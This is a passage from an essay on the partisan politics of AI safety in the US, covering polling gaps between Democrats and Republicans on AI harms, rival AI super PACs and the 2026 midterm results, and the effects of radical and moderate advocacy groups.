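A congressional aide usually sees who sponsors a bill before reading its definitions. Sanders calls himself a democratic socialist, and his co-sponsors, Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari, are Democrats. The bill's content also makes it look left-wing, because a new cabinet department and compulsory product approval resemble policies that Republicans have opposed for decades. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, speculates that the gap in support for a pause (58 per cent on the left, 44 per cent on the right) could partly reflect the contrast between Sanders's bill and Trump's refusal. Though speculative, this explanation shows how readily people identify a policy with the person proposing it.

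In Sanders's defence, no Republican senator had introduced a ban, and he can attract far more attention than most of his colleagues. Bannon's support helps with some conservative voters, but he has no vote in Congress, and such alliances can be brief. Gingrich, for example, later disowned the climate ad he made with Nancy Pelosi. Researchers could measure Sanders's effect quite easily by showing Republican legislators or aides the same bill under his name or a Republican's. Until someone does, we can't tell how much of their resistance is to Sanders, how much to the ban and how much to the claim about extinction.

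### Concrete harms, one at a time

Some concrete harms divide the parties much more than others. Harm to children is probably the least divisive, because both parties distrust large technology companies and legislators don't want to defend a chatbot that encouraged a child's suicide. In July 2024, the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. In April 2025, the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on sexual deepfakes by 409 to 2. These votes are better evidence of agreement than the 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws, because senators partly staged that vote.

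Even a bill to protect children can become partisan if it seems to regulate speech. The House did not vote on the Kids Online Safety Act before that Congress ended, partly because Republican leaders feared it would allow the government to censor lawful opinions. The gap between the parties is clearer when adults' speech is at stake. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 70 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans wanted the government to restrict false information online. Advocates who open with deepfakes should therefore probably discuss consent and fraud before misinformation.

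Algorithmic bias has divided the parties more deeply. Democrats Ron Wyden, Cory Booker and Yvette Clarke have introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act several times since 2019. The bill would require companies to assess how automated systems affect decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. In July 2025, Trump issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, and that December he criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination in his order on state laws. The parties already disagreed about race, sex and what counts as fairness. A system that wrongly rejects job applicants could worry people in either party, but if an advocate calls this discrimination, many Republicans will hear an argument they already oppose.

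Polls help compare other harms with extinction. The University of Maryland asked whether publicly shared deepfakes should carry labels. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked employed Americans whether they worried about losing their job or working hours to AI. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, asked likely voters whether they agreed that the most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch. The institute campaigns for stricter AI policy, and people tend to agree with survey statements, so its totals may overstate agreement, although that wouldn't necessarily distort the gap between parties.

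| Answer, 2026 unless undated | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes should carry labels (undated) | 81% | 83% | 2 | University of Maryland |
| The most powerful AI needs an off switch (undated) | 88% | 83% | 5 | AI Policy Institute |
| AI development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 | The Blaze, by 2024 vote |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
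| Worried about losing job or hours | 50% | 32% | 18 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Against a data centre in own community | 81% | 58% | 23 | The Pulse of NH |
| Very concerned about AI's effect on the environment | about 67% | about 40% | about 27 | Common Dreams |
| High risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | The Pulse of NH |

Extinction risk divides the public more than deepfakes do, but less than inequality or the environment. An advocate who switched from extinction to inequality would probably sound more partisan.

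Besides the gap between the parties, it also matters to a legislator how many of her own party's voters agree with her. Data centres divide the parties more than extinction does, but 58 per cent of Republicans oppose having one nearby, so a Republican member of Congress who objects to one is siding with most of her party's voters. If she warns of extinction, only about a quarter of them agree that the risk is high. Computer hacking may be the safest subject after children and deepfakes, since majorities in both parties told the ABC pollsters that there was a high risk of AI breaking into secure systems. This would suit an advocate who opens with the attack on Hugging Face, as long as the listener accepts that people had lost control of the agents.

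All these figures describe the public. Legislators can be more divided than their voters, as they were on whether to regulate AI at all. In the ABC poll, 54 per cent of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little, although their president disagreed.

### Money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, outside groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that by November it had raised $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. Public First wants stricter safeguards. Its leaders are Brad Carson, who co-founded the harm-first group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and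 Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman.

Anthropic is Public First's best-known backer. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, and by November Koltai put the total at $40 million. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gifts on elections. A gift for other work can still free up money for campaigning, though. The gifts also feed the industry groups' accusation that safety rules would favour Anthropic.

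Both networks have separate arms for Democratic and Republican candidates, whereas in US climate politics, oil and gas companies gave mostly to Republicans. The networks' largest donors are less balanced. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million during the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans' $50 million also went mostly to Republicans. Another group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend at least $100 million on candidates who would carry out Trump's AI agenda, according to Futurism's *Groups Set Up to Shill AI and Data Centers*.

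### What the advertisements were about

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. One arm of Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA". Another called Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the closest the Gober advertisement came to mentioning AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Public First's arms also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

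Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on catastrophic risk, was running for Congress in Manhattan. An affiliate of Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE. Yet Wright (2026) points out in *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms* that one of Leading the Future's backers co-founded Palantir. Bores answered that he had left the company over its ICE contract.

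These groups spend heavily on research into what persuades voters, so their silence about AI suggests they thought other subjects would win more votes. That silence also means neither network led many voters to associate extinction risk with a party. But legislators know who paid for an advertisement even if it only mentions ICE.

Candidates themselves were more willing to discuss data centres. Both Republicans and Democrats ran advertisements that mentioned them, and NPR counted more than $45 million spent on these advertisements between January and early September, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

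### The midterm results

The table shows some of the races in which AI money or AI policy was prominent. The primaries were between Democrats, so only the November races pit the parties against each other.

| Race in 2026 | AI money | How AI featured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th District, Democratic primary | over $8.1 million against Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores had co-written the RAISE Act | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
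| North Carolina, Valerie Foushee's Democratic primary | over $1.6 million from a Public First arm for Foushee | Foushee co-chairs her party's House commission on AI | Foushee won |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future for Republican Darline Graham | Democrat Annie Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" | Andrews won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First helped Democrat Manny Rutinel | Rutinel made his work on state AI laws central | Rutinel won |
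| Florida, governor | over $2 million from Leading the Future for Republican Byron Donalds | Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules | Donalds won |

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a seat in the House with help from Public First. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 won, and Leading the Future backed 48, of whom at least 41 won. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it put much of its money into safe seats. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side supported by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a winner by the morning after the election.

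These results support only limited conclusions. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in Fortune's tally of the closest races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). So support for stricter rules doesn't seem to have protected Republicans in close races. Lasher and Bores both supported AI safety, so Lasher's victory is weak evidence of how voters view it. Exit polls suggest that AI mattered to voters. In one, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were crucial or a major factor in their decision, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports, but these voters could have been thinking about electricity bills.

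On election night, Jon Ossoff, the newly re-elected Democratic senator from Georgia, said that "Tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own creation risks human extinction. He turned the extinction claim into an accusation against billionaires, a natural theme for Democrats when so many of those billionaires fund Republicans. Casar said the new majority must protect people's "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires".

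Democrats now have a good electoral reason to adopt the issue, and if Merkley and Stecula are right, climate politics went wrong for advocates at this same stage. Republicans could react by treating concern about AI as a Democratic position, or they could conclude that loyalty to the industry lost them seats. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to, and Donalds distanced himself from his funders' position. In July, Public First Action began a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The new Congress hasn't met, so it is too early to tell which reaction will prevail.

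### Outspoken groups and moderate ones

Some advocates of modest laws fear that louder groups will make all AI safety advocates look extreme. Researchers call this a negative radical flank effect. The effect can also be positive if a moderate group looks more reasonable beside a radical one.

In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate. Participants supported a moderate group more if another group in the same movement used tactics such as destroying property, which made the moderate group seem less radical by contrast. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have this effect. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory, after the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway. People who had become more aware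 of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group.

ControlAI's demand for a ban is radical, but it campaigns through emails and meetings. If the experiments apply to AI, the demand alone won't make audits seem more moderate to the public. It might still help in negotiations. After Sanders proposed a ban, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI could describe his position as "more measured", though nobody knows whether that won him any votes.

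On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server. Anyone can join the server, so posting there doesn't make him a representative of the group. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

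Transformer reports that people in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many outsiders on social media joked about it or cheered. These outsiders seemed angrier about billionaires than about superintelligence. Transformer also argues that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have not produced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people, and that organised politics gives frightened people something better to do. The argument is reasonable, but even one attack can damage a small movement.

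No study seems to have measured how the attack affected legislators of either party. The positive effect in the experiments depended on people seeing the moderate group as separate from the radical one. Sacks instead describes researchers, donors, former officials and protesters as a single conspiracy, the "Doomer Industrial Complex." A Republican who accepts that description may hold even PauseAI's critics responsible for the actions of a man who posted on PauseAI's server.

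Moderate groups can make the separation clearer by acting before an opponent demands it. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.
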